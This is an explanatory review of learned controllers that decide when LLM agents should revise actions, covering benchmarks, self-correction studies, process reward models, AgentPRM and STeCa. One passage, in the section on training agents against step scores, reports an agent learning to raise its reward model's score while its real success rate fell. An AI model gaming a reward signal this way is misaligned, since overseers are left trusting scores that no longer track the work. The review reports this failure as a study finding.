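# Learned controllers that decide when an LLM agent should revise its actions

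## The problem of correcting an agent during a task

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by acting in an environment, such as a website, a set of files or a simulated kitchen, and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Such tasks can run to dozens of steps, and a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Researchers have therefore built components that monitor an attempt while it runs and intervene when it seems to be going wrong. A learned controller is a component that learns from data when to intervene. An intervention is any change it makes to the attempt: a message to the agent, an undone action, a replacement action, or a handover to a stronger model. The timing of interventions matters because they use computation and can also derail an agent that was about to succeed.

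### An unwashed knife

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of text games about household chores. The agent types commands such as "go to", "take" and "clean", and the game returns a line of text after each. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used way of prompting agents to write short "thoughts" between actions. The paper prints three attempts at one ALFWorld chore, putting a clean knife on a countertop.

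In one failed run, the agent's first thought is that it needs to find a clean knife and put it on a countertop. It finds no knife on countertop 1, takes one from countertop 2, and puts it on countertop 1. The game returns its ordinary confirmation, "You put the knife 1 in/on the countertop 1." But the task does not end, because the agent never washed the knife. The agent then keeps repeating the same command, and each time the game returns "Nothing happens."

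The agent's first wrong action was to walk back to countertop 1 instead of going to the sink. Yao and colleagues suspect that the problem began earlier, when the phrase "find a clean knife" led the model to treat the knife as already clean. Nothing in the game's replies indicated either mistake. In the successful run, the agent searched six cabinets and three drawers before finding the same knife, and it needed 16 actions to complete the task. The failing agent had found its knife on the countertop by action five, so someone comparing the two runs at that point might well have preferred the failing one.

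*STeCa* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes such tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The agent receives an instruction u. At each step t it picks an action a_t based on u and everything that has happened so far, and the environment returns an observation o_t. The trajectory (u, a_1, o_1, …, a_m, o_m) is the full record of one attempt. An attempt ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a step limit, and the environment gives a final reward between 0 and 1 only at that point. In ALFWorld the final reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

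"Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the environment's full state. Shridhar and colleagues explain that an agent in ALFWorld sees only the effect of its last action and whatever is at its current location. Whether the knife is clean is part of the state, but the game listed it only as "a knife 1". The only sign that the knife was dirty was the lack of a cleaning action in the trajectory.

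Some errors are easier to see. In another of the printed runs, the agent tried to clean the knife before going to the sink and immediately got the reply "Nothing happens". It still repeated the same loop of commands until the end of the printout. ALFWorld's failure replies don't indicate what went wrong, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to pick the same one again. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) describes a less obvious error. Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, was asked to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, then kept trying to clean and place the towel until it reached the 50-step limit.

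ALFWorld is one of seven benchmarks that recur in research on controllers:

- ALFWorld has six types of household chore, with 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in rooms the agent has never met.
- VirtualHome also simulates household activities, and an attempt succeeds if the home ends up in a predefined target state.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent searches, clicks and buys a product to match a written request, with partial credit for a near miss.
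- AppWorld simulates everyday phone and computer apps, which the agent operates by writing code.
- HotPotQA asks questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
- GAIA poses questions for a general assistant that call for web browsing, reading files and using tools, each with a short answer that is easy to check.
- MuSiQue chains simple questions together so that each one depends on the answer to the one before.

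### Whether, when and how to step in

A controller reading the knife run has to decide whether the agent needs help and, if so, at which step and in what form.

Deciding whether to intervene is hard because agents often recover from errors by themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories of agents using desktop software and websites. The agents resolved 725 of those errors without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on the desktop benchmark and 32.8% on the web benchmark, and the median recovery took two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. A controller tuned to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably interrupt Claude Sonnet 4.5 too often, and newer agents may need even less help.

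Recovering from an error is not the same as finishing the task, though. When agents resolved every marked error in an attempt, they completed the task 60.0% of the time. When they resolved only some, the figure was 18.0%, no better than the 20.6% for attempts in which they resolved none. (Easier tasks probably produce both more recoveries and more completions, so not all of that gap is the effect of recovering.)

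Duan and colleagues treat timing as a choice between "Wait" and "Intervene" at each step after a suspected error. Waiting gives the agent a chance to recover and the controller more evidence, but it uses up steps, and some errors become permanent. In the knife run, the agent could have picked the knife up again and washed it at any time before the step limit. In WebShop, an error can end the attempt. In one run that Yao and colleagues printed, the request was for apple cinnamon banana chips under $50, but the agent opened the page for an $85 strawberry banana product and clicked "Buy Now". That click ended the attempt with a score of 0.125 out of 1, so a controller that waited to see the result would have been too late to correct the error.

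Another question is what form the correction should take. Telling the agent to wash the knife first, undoing the "put", substituting "go to sinkbasin 1" or handing over to a better model might each rescue the knife run, but these options use very different amounts of resources. Duan and colleagues predicted which errors the agents would fail to resolve but did not carry out any interventions. They point out that the benefit would depend on the content of the help as well as its timing.

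### Where the decision can sit

One option is to have a separate model read the trajectory, without changing the agent. Duan and colleagues' ReCoF combines classifiers trained on past errors with the output of a prompted language model. It caught 74.7% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to resolve, against 56.6% for the prompted model alone. Process reward models, which learn to predict how good a single step is, can also serve as the separate model. This approach works even when the agent's weights are closed, but it requires running a second model and often fitting it to the particular agent. ReCoF needed a different decision threshold for each of the three agents it monitored.

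The agent itself can instead be trained to decide when to revise. Wang and colleagues train the agent on trajectories that contain a wrong action, then a reflection and the right action, so that revising becomes part of choosing the next action. This removes the extra component, but it requires access to the agent's weights and gives the operator no simple way to adjust how often the agent revises.

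A programmer can instead write a fixed rule for when the agent should revise its actions. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues released with ALFWorld in 2020 normally issued its most likely command and searched for alternatives only after a failure. Such a rule needs no training data about when to intervene. In the knife run, it would have triggered at the sixth action, the first to return "Nothing happens". Rewording the "put" command at that point would not have helped, because the knife still needed to be washed.

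### Why not tell the agent to check itself?

The simplest controller would be a line in the prompt asking the model to review its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of the maths problems. Some earlier papers had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to stop revising as soon as the model was right. With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K.

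The stopping rule only decided whether the model should revise and gave it no help with the mathematics. The gap between 84.3% and 74.7% therefore roughly measures how much GPT-3.5 gained on those problems from a perfect decision about whether to revise. The gap on CommonSenseQA was far larger, but there even switching answers at random can only help if the procedure changes only wrong answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

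Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training can change this. Before fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After fine-tuning on examples of corrections, the best variant gained only 1.8 points between its first and second answers. They found two reasons for this. The examples showed the original model's mistakes, which differed from those the trained model made. The models also tended to learn to give their best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

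SCoRe trains the model on its own attempts in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. In the second, both answers earn reward, and the second answer also gets a bonus proportional to its reward minus the first answer's. Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore earns extra reward, while changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a large penalty. After training, the model's accuracy was 60.0% on first answers and 64.4% on second answers.

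Most of that turnaround came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Interventions by an agent's controller can have the same two effects. The recovery rate is the share of attempts that would have failed but succeed because of the intervention, and the disruption rate is the share that would have succeeded but fail because of it.

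Newer models correct themselves better even without special training, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 and found that, pooled across models, reviewing their answers improved results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify, where Haiku rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, Haiku changed 13.25% from right to wrong and ended up half a point lower. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, but asking for a review remains risky when the model has no good way to check the answer.

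Agents do at least get feedback from their environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a test on 191 partial trajectories that contained failed tool calls. An agent trained by reinforcement learning corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the same model before that training. Even after training, more than half of the errors remained after one step. An error that produces no failure message, like the unwashed knife, is presumably harder to correct.

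Self-review can also repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. Dutta and Hsiao had an agent write itself a new plan after each failed try at an ALFWorld task. In one task, it concluded every time that it should have taken the lettuce from the fridge, although there was no lettuce there. But finding an error and fixing it are partly separate skills. *AhaPro* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tyen and colleagues in which models corrected their reasoning better once they had the location of the error. A controller could therefore locate errors for the agent to fix.

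### Metareasoning and deferral

Research on when further thought is worthwhile, known as metareasoning, predates language models. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) traces it to Horvitz in 1990 and Russell and Wefald in 1991. In metareasoning, a computation is worth doing when its expected benefit outweighs the time and resources it uses. The paper applies this idea to simulated navigation and motion tasks, without a language model. Its controller chooses between a fast learned reflex and a slower planner. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead adds αk units, where α is the time added per step planned. To judge when the reflex is unreliable, the controller uses an uncertainty score computed from the outputs of several copies of the reflex network.

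A second precursor is learning to defer, in which a classifier learns to pass a case to an expert, usually a person, when the expert is likely enough to do better to justify consulting them. Handing over an agent's task partway through follows the same logic, but the expert takes on a half-finished job, possibly after the agent has already done damage, and the decision whether to hand over recurs at every step.

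Carried over to agents, the metareasoning rule is to intervene at step t when

P(success | intervene at t) − P(success | wait) > c,

where c is the cost of the intervention, expressed on the same scale as the chance of success. The rule is easy to write down and hard to apply, since any single attempt follows only one of the two branches. A controller has to estimate the other from different attempts, or from fresh runs of the agent started at the same step.

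## How a single step is scored

To apply the metareasoning rule, a controller needs a step score, which estimates how likely the agent is to succeed if left alone. Some researchers obtain this score by running the agent forward many times from the same step, and then often train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the results. Others ask a strong language model or a person whether the step was good, which is somewhat different from estimating the agent's chance of success.

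### The expected final reward

Let s_t stand for everything the agent has to go on at step t: the instruction and all earlier actions and observations. Let π stand for the agent, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action (a "policy" in reinforcement learning). The score of an action a_t is the final reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then carries on by itself to the end:

Q^π(s_t, a_t) = E[ r(u, τ) | s_t, a_t, then follow π ]

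Here τ is the finished trajectory for instruction u, and r(u, τ) is its final reward. In ALFWorld, where that reward is 0 or 1, the score is the probability of success. WebShop gives partial credit, so a score of 0.5 could mean an even chance of total success or total failure, or a guaranteed half-match. The state's value, V^π(s_t), is the average of Q over the actions the agent might choose at s_t.

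An action's score depends on the agent's policy, π. Putting down the unwashed knife was a mistake that the agent could still have undone. That action scores near zero if the agent tends to repeat failed commands, but fairly high if the agent is flexible enough to recover most of the time.

### Estimating a score from rollouts

The direct method is to restore the environment to the point just after the action, let the agent finish the task N times, and count the K successes. The fraction K/N is a Monte Carlo estimate of the score. If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of the estimate is

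√( p(1 − p) / N )

With p = 0.5 and N = 16, the standard error is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, so estimates of 0.375 or 0.625 would be common. Comparing two actions is harder because both estimates are noisy. The standard error of their difference is about 0.18, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 rollouts per action.

Those rollouts are slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters needed three to six seconds for each step of reasoning and action. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) avoids restarting from the middle of an attempt. The agent plays each training task several times from the beginning, and an action's score is the average result of all trajectories that contain the same history followed by the same action. But few histories occur more than once, so many of the averages must come from a single attempt.

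Work on mathematics has often used a cruder rule that labels a step 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds and 0 otherwise. With 16 rollouts, an action that leads to success only 10% of the time would get the label 1 in about 81% of cases (1 − 0.9^16). More rollouts make this worse, because they give a weak step more chances to succeed by luck.

### Training a model to predict the score

A controller overseeing a live attempt usually can't run rollouts, because it can't return a real website to an earlier state 16 times. A process reward model (PRM) instead learns from past rollouts to predict the score from the text of the trajectory.

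Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a typical design. They take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place two small layers that output a single number. They read off that number at the end of each step. The usual training loss, as Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give it in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, is the cross-entropy between the PRM's output r_i for step i and the rollout estimate q_i = K_i/N_i, averaged over n steps:

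L = −(1/n) Σ_i [ q_i log r_i + (1 − q_i) log(1 − r_i) ]

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeeded, so q = 0.25. A PRM that outputs 0.25 has a loss of 0.56 on that step, and one that outputs 0.9 has a loss of 1.75. Across many similar steps, the loss is lowest when the PRM outputs the average of their labels. Squared error, (r_i − q_i)², is lowest at the same output, and some PRMs use it instead.

Noisy labels are tolerable because random errors partly cancel out over similar steps, so a process reward model (PRM) can be more accurate than any one of the estimates it learned from. The errors of the "any success" rule are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel.

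### Labels from language models and from people

Researchers can ask a strong language model to judge the steps instead of running rollouts. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) prompts the model to identify the first incorrect step in a trajectory and provide a corrected action. The prompt defines an incorrect step by a list of faults, such as a wrong tool, wrong parameters or a milestone reached out of order. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes two variants: Web-Shepherd scores web navigation against a checklist of subgoals, and SWE-PRM uses proprietary models directly to score software agents.

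The earliest scores for individual steps came from human labels. PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, contains human judgements of about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions. *StepWiser* (2025) describes such labelling as generally infeasible for larger and more varied data.

Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources in mathematics by training PRMs on each. They first tested how well each PRM located the first error in a solution. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples had an average F1 score of 56.5, against 46.5 for 860,000 samples labelled by a language model and 40.1 for the same 860,000 labelled by rollouts. They then used each PRM to pick the best of eight complete solutions, and the order reversed. Rollout labels led with 65.9% accuracy, followed by the language model's labels with 65.3% and human labels with 64.9%. (Those differences are small, and a simple majority vote among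 the eight solutions did better than any of them, at 66.2%.)

Zhang and colleagues explain that a rollout measures the chance of reaching the right answer, while a human annotator judges whether the current step is correct. These can disagree, because a model can reach the right answer after a wrong step or a wrong answer after a right one. They treat this as a defect of rollout labels, which it is when the goal is to find mistakes in a proof. But a controller deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs an estimate of whether the agent will succeed. If the controller does intervene, correctness labels might still help it tell the agent where the mistake was.

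### Why "correct" is a poor label for an agent's step

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that actions in agent tasks are not clearly correct or incorrect. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back" and lose only a step or two. An agent posting a comment may have to leave the page to log in first, which looks like a detour if each step is judged by whether it brings the agent closer to the comment box.

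Searching raises the same difficulty. In the successful knife run, opening each empty cabinet achieved nothing by itself, but marking those steps wrong would teach an agent to stop looking. If they were marked right, though, an agent could open the same empty cabinet forever and still be marked right each time.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories from agents answering questions and using tools. Experts labelled 8,509 steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). Two experts labelled each step and agreed 89.1% of the time. Of the twenty language models tested on reproducing these labels, the best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched 81.6% of them but found the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories. The researchers examined two models in detail, and both had the most trouble with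 neutral steps, often marking them as positive. Whether a search was worthwhile often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores the results.

An attempt can also fail despite a high share of correct steps. Of the five agents whose trajectories Fan and colleagues collected, Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

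Agents' ability to recover from mistakes also undermines a popular way to reduce the number of rollouts, which is to find the first wrong step by binary search. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM does this in mathematics. The search works best if a solution is correct up to some point and wrong from then on. An agent's chance of success can fall after a bad click and rise again after the next click, so there may be no such point.

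The expected final reward avoids most of these problems, because it credits a detour only if the detour helps. However, rollouts can score a search using information the agent didn't have. In a game where the knife is in a drawer, every rollout that begins by opening cabinet 3 finds it empty, so that action scores slightly lower than opening the drawer, although the agent couldn't have known where the knife was. A PRM is given only what the agent observed. If it is trained on enough different rooms, its score for opening a cabinet should approach the average over all the places where the knife might have been.

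### Promise and progress

AgentPRM, the model that Xi and colleagues built, scores a step on two things. "Promise" is the expected final reward, Q. "Progress" is how much the step changed it, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A^π(s_t, a_t) = Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t)

The environment in these tasks is deterministic and gives no reward before the end, so the value of the current state equals the score of the previous action. Progress is therefore the current action's score minus the previous action's score, Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). A step with a score of 0.5 represents positive progress if the previous score was 0.3 and negative progress if it was 0.8.

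Writing M_t for the PRM's output at step t and Q̂_t for its training target, the loss has one term for each:

L_Q = E[ ½ (M_t − Q̂_t)² ]

L_A = E[ ( (M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1}) )² ]

L = L_Q + β L_A, with β = 1

The second term, L_A, uses no information that the first lacks, since a PRM that hit every target exactly would have zero loss on both. It penalizes errors that differ between consecutive steps. L_A is zero if two consecutive scores are both 0.1 too high, but it adds a penalty if one is 0.1 too high and the next 0.1 too low, because the PRM then has the size of the change wrong, and perhaps its direction. Xi and colleagues use the login example to argue for L_A, but an exact score would already credit the login step, because the agent can't post without it. L_A probably helps by making an imperfect PRM better at telling neighbouring steps apart.

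Xi and colleagues also do without separate rollouts from every step. They collect 16 complete trajectories per task and compute the targets from the PRM's own current scores, a technique known as temporal-difference learning. For each step they calculate

δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_{t−1}

where r_t is the reward at that step (zero until the last) and γ is a discount on later rewards. They add up this step's δ and all later ones, shrinking each by a further factor of γλ with λ = 0.95, to get an estimated advantage Â_t. The target is then Q̂_t = Â_t + M_{t−1}, except at the last step, where it is the actual final reward. News of how the attempt ended thus spreads backwards to earlier steps.

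They tested the PRM mainly with beam search, which keeps several partial attempts going at once, tries several next actions from each and retains the ones with the highest scores. The tasks were WebShop, BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms) and TextCraft (making Minecraft items from recipes). With Qwen2.5-3B as the agent, eight attempts kept and eight actions tried from each, the results were:

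| What the scoring model learned | WebShop, success % | BabyAI, reward | TextCraft, success % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress (AgentPRM) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The WebShop test had 100 tasks, so the standard error of a 76% success rate is about four points, and a lead of 19 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.7-point lead over promise alone on BabyAI, from 90 tasks, is too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, removing the progress term, L_A, lowered performance, so the term accounts for some of the gain.

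AgentPRM's comparison with rollout labels is less conclusive. On WebShop, AgentPRM scored 76.0% against 70.5% for a PRM trained on rollout labels, and it used about half as many sampled tokens. But those labels followed the "any success" rule, and labels averaged over rollouts might have done better.

Beam search also needs an environment that can hold several versions of the same attempt. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents in general, because actions in an outside environment have uncertain outcomes and the agent can't list future states in advance. A controller attached to one live attempt has to work with a single history.

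### Ranking actions before the agent takes one

Even with a single history, an agent can propose several next actions and carry out only the one with the highest score, without having to undo any action.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, built a scorer for this purpose. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial attempts and spends more rollouts on the promising branches, to estimate Q for alternative actions at the same step. At each step along the best trajectory, they paired the action taken, a^w, with the alternative that had the lowest estimate, a^l. They then trained a small language model π_θ to prefer the first, starting from a reference copy π_ref:

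L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(a^w)/π_ref(a^w)) − β log(π_θ(a^l)/π_ref(a^l)) ) ]

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a weight, and every probability is conditional on the instruction and history. An action's score is β log(π_θ(a)/π_ref(a)), which measures how much more likely training has made the action. With five candidates per step, a 1.3-billion-parameter scorer raised the average reward of Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, from 0.30 to 0.61 on WebShop and from 0.20 to 0.35 on HotPotQA. Training on preferences between whole trajectories reached only 0.50 on WebShop, so the step-level labels helped.

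*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) uses an even smaller scorer, with about 11 million parameters, for agents that browse live websites. A frozen vision-language model proposes three actions, and the scorer picks one. The scorer learns from about 300,000 logged steps by implicit Q-learning, which moves each score towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) estimates the value of the next state, giving more weight to the better actions recorded there. The score is therefore closer to what an improved agent would achieve than to what the original one did. On 590 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, success rose from 38.8% to 55.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 69.1% to 76.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 82.4% to 88.8% for GPT-4.1. Choosing among the three actions at random lowered GPT-4.1's success to 72.1%, below its original 82.4%.

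It is less clear how much of this depended on the training. When GPT-4.1, prompted but not trained for the task, chose among the 7B agent's three candidates, the success rate was 54.3%, compared with 55.7% for the trained scorer, and each figure has an error of more than a percentage point. The trained scorer's advantage there was mostly its lower running cost.

Biré and colleagues also examined one flight-booking task that the 7B agent always failed, using GPT-4.1's successful run as the standard. In about half the steps, the right action was not among the three candidates, and they conclude that the agent's proposals were the main bottleneck. But when the right action was available, the scorer chose it only 27% of the time, no better than picking one of the three at random. One task with one reference solution is thin evidence, but it shows that a scorer with good average results can be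 useless on a particular task.

### Training the agent and triggering an intervention

A score can also serve as the reward for training the agent. In each round, Choudhury collected 10,000 trajectories, trained a PRM on them, and then trained the agent to choose higher-scoring actions while staying close to its previous version. Over three rounds, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 64.9% to 88.1%, without any ranking at test time. GPT-4o scored 65.7% with the same prompt.

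An agent trained against a process reward model (PRM) can learn to raise its PRM score without getting better at the task. When Choudhury continued training against a PRM built from 10,000 trajectories, the agent's average PRM score kept rising while its success rate fell from 82% to 70%. Comparing several PRMs trained on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together.

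Step scores come closest to doing a controller's job when a score below a threshold triggers an intervention. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used such a trigger while collecting training data. A prompted language model rated each step from 0 to 10, and if the rating was 3 or below, the agent went back and retook the step with an improved action. Qwen3-8B trained on the resulting data reached 29.5% on MuSiQue, compared with 23.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A variant that rewound more often reached 19.1%. These results come from running the trained agent without the trigger, so they show that the triggered corrections were useful for training, but not whether the trigger would help during a live task.

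Triggering a revision requires more from a score than ranking candidate actions does. Ranking only requires the correct order within a single step, so adding 0.3 to every score would change nothing. A threshold has to work across different steps and tasks, so the same shift could prevent any revision from being triggered. Scores from Zhai and colleagues' method are unsuitable for a threshold without further work, because they measure preference between actions and have no fixed meaning as probabilities.

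Even a perfect estimate of the probability of success covers only one side of the metareasoning rule, because it doesn't show how much an intervention would help. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success that no available help would change, and another has a 60% chance that a hint would raise to 90%, a 50% threshold triggers an intervention only in the first. Thresholds on PRM scores have made poor triggers in agent experiments, and some newer monitors learn the measured effect of intervening instead.

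### When the agent changes

Since a score is defined for a particular agent, replacing the agent makes it inaccurate even if the PRM was perfect before. Qiao and colleagues split the error into two parts. If π₁ is the agent whose rollouts trained the PRM and π₂ is the one now in use, then

r − Q^{π₂} = (r − Q^{π₁}) + (Q^{π₁} − Q^{π₂})

The first part is the PRM's ordinary prediction error, which more data can reduce. The second is the real difference between the two agents, which more rollouts from π₁ can't reduce. In a test on mathematical problems with images, a PRM scored partial solutions that a weaker 2-billion-parameter model then had to finish. The scores were too high on average, and the excess was larger on unfamiliar problems. A controller with such a PRM would intervene too rarely on a weaker agent and, by the same reasoning, too often on a stronger one.

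One remedy combines several process reward models (PRMs) and gives more weight to the ones that give lower scores. This makes sense when the new agent is weaker, but after an upgrade to a better model it would push the scores in the wrong direction.

A scorer's rankings carry over to a different agent much better than its estimates of how well the agent will do. The scorer that Zhai and colleagues trained on Phi-3-mini's attempts also improved GPT-4-turbo on WebShop, from 0.58 to 0.64, though the gain was much smaller than Phi-3-mini's. On HotPotQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 with that scorer and 0.46 with one trained on its own attempts. *ProAct* goes further and replaces the agent with random play, which can get through more than 1,000 games of the number puzzle 2048 in under three seconds. Random play gives a poor estimate of how well the agent will do, but it can still indicate which positions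 are better.

In Choudhury's experiments, the first PRM helped the next version of the agent more than it helped the original agent, on which it was trained. Using this PRM to choose among 16 candidates raised the original agent's success rate from 64.9% to 67.9%, or four more games out of 134, and the newer agent's from 73.9% to 84.3%. The newer agent probably proposed better candidates, and it was still similar enough to the original for the PRM's scores to be useful.

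Rollouts of the agent alone measure its chance of success with no help at any later step. Once the controller is running, however, it can wait now and still intervene later. The rollout score therefore underestimates the value of waiting wherever later help would work, and a controller that doesn't correct for this will tend to intervene too soon.

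## STeCa: training an agent on repaired mistakes

STeCa uses step scores to build training data. Wang and colleagues let an agent practise on tasks for which they have an expert's solution and use rollouts to find the first action that lowered its chance of success. They then write a continuation in which the agent recognises the mistake and takes the expert's action instead, and they train the agent on these repaired trajectories. No separate controller runs at test time, so the agent itself has to learn when to revise. (The name stands for "Step-Level Trajectory Calibration". Calibration here means repair and has nothing to do with the accuracy of predicted probabilities.)

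### Finding the first mistake

Training starts from expert trajectories, which are complete records of successful attempts: 2,851 for ALFWorld and 4,920 for VirtualHome. The original records contain no reasoning, so GPT-4o wrote a plausible thought to go before each action. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, to reproduce the experts' thoughts and actions. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises

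L_SFT = −E[ Σ_t log π(a_t | u, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}) ]

where a_t now covers both the thought and the action. The result is a base agent that can do many of the tasks but has trained only on histories without mistakes, so it has no examples of what to do after one.

The base agent then explores the training tasks. It starts from a point on the expert's path and chooses its own next action. An action's score is the average final reward of five rollouts, in which the agent samples its choices at random rather than always taking the likeliest one. Write q(a_t) for the score of the expert's action at step t, and q(â_{t+1}) for the score of the agent's own action at the next step. The rule flags the agent's action as a mistake if

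q(â_{t+1}) − q(a_t) < δ, with δ ≥ 0

This difference is an estimate of what AgentPRM calls progress.

The paper describes a flagged action as one whose score is "significantly lower" than the previous one, but the printed rule also flags small increases when δ is positive. With δ = 0.1, an action that raised the score from 0.60 to 0.65 would count as a mistake, because 0.05 is less than 0.1. To require a fall of a certain size, δ would have to be negative. The experiments set δ to zero, so this slip doesn't affect the results. With that setting, any fall counts as a mistake, even one caused by a single extra failure among five rollouts.

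### Writing the repair

STeCa stops exploration at the first flagged action and gives GPT-4o the history, the flagged action and the expert's action for that step. The prompt describes the last step as not optimal and requests a thought that acknowledges this and leads to the expert's action. The expert's remaining steps complete the trajectory.

In the knife task, the agent might pick up the knife and walk to the countertop, while the expert goes to the sink. If four of five rollouts succeed when they start just after the agent picks up the knife, but only two of five succeed when they start at the countertop, the rule flags the walk. GPT-4o could then write that the knife is still dirty and needs washing first. In the rest of the repaired trajectory, the agent goes to the sink ("go to sinkbasin 1"), washes the knife, walks back and puts it on the countertop.

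That repair works because walking to the wrong place does no harm. But the expert's remaining steps come from an attempt without the mistake, so they may not fit the situation the mistake created. If the agent has put the knife in a drawer, an expert sequence that begins with washing it will fail. The method as described doesn't replay the joined trajectory to check that it finishes the task.

The paper's example illustrates the intended behaviour but is weak evidence that the agent behaves this way. The agent has to put two pans on a countertop. It overlooks a pan in cabinet 2, walks to cabinet 3, reflects, and types "take pan 1 from cabinet 2". The command succeeds, although ALFWorld normally lets an agent take things only from where it is standing. The contents of cabinet 3 also differ between the printed runs. It holds only a plate when two other agents open it, but a pot and a pan when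 the STeCa agent arrives.

GPT-4o also writes each reflection using information the agent lacked. If the expert goes straight to the drawer that holds the knife, GPT-4o has to justify that choice even though nothing in the history indicates that the knife is there. Training on such reflections could teach the agent to give confident reasons for guesses.

### Weighting the training examples

The final training combines the repaired trajectories with the base agent's successful attempts and a third set built from failed attempts. The third set supplies the expert's actions from the first wrong step onwards, without any reflection.

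Each example gets a weight that depends on how far the agent's path strayed from the expert's. The distance comes from dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may differ in length. For sequences x and y with n_x and n_y steps, it fills in a table of cumulative costs:

D(i, j) = d(x_i, y_j) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

d_nDTW(x, y) = D(n_x, n_y) / √(n_x² + n_y²)

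Here d(x_i, y_j) measures how different two single actions are. Let e_c be the repaired continuation from step t, e_{t:m} the expert's continuation from the same step, and ê the agent's own continuation containing the mistake. Let ẽ be a complete successful attempt by the agent and e the expert's attempt at the same task. The three rewards are

r_c = 1 + η · d_nDTW(e_c, ê) for a repaired trajectory

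r_s = 1 + η · d_nDTW(e_{t:m}, ê) for an expert continuation

r_e = 1 − η · d_nDTW(ẽ, e) for the agent's own success

Larger mistakes therefore give their corrections more weight, and roundabout successes count for less. Training maximises

L(θ) = E[ r_c log π_θ(e_c | e_{1:t−1}) ] + E[ r_s log π_θ(e_{t:m} | e_{1:t−1}) ] + E[ r_e log π_θ(ẽ | u) ]

Read literally, the first term omits the wrong action, because e_{1:t−1} ends just before it. But a reflection on a mistake makes sense only if the mistake is in the agent's history, and the paper's example and test histories both include it. On this second reading, a repaired trajectory differs from an expert continuation only in that its history contains the wrong action and its next thought refers to that action.

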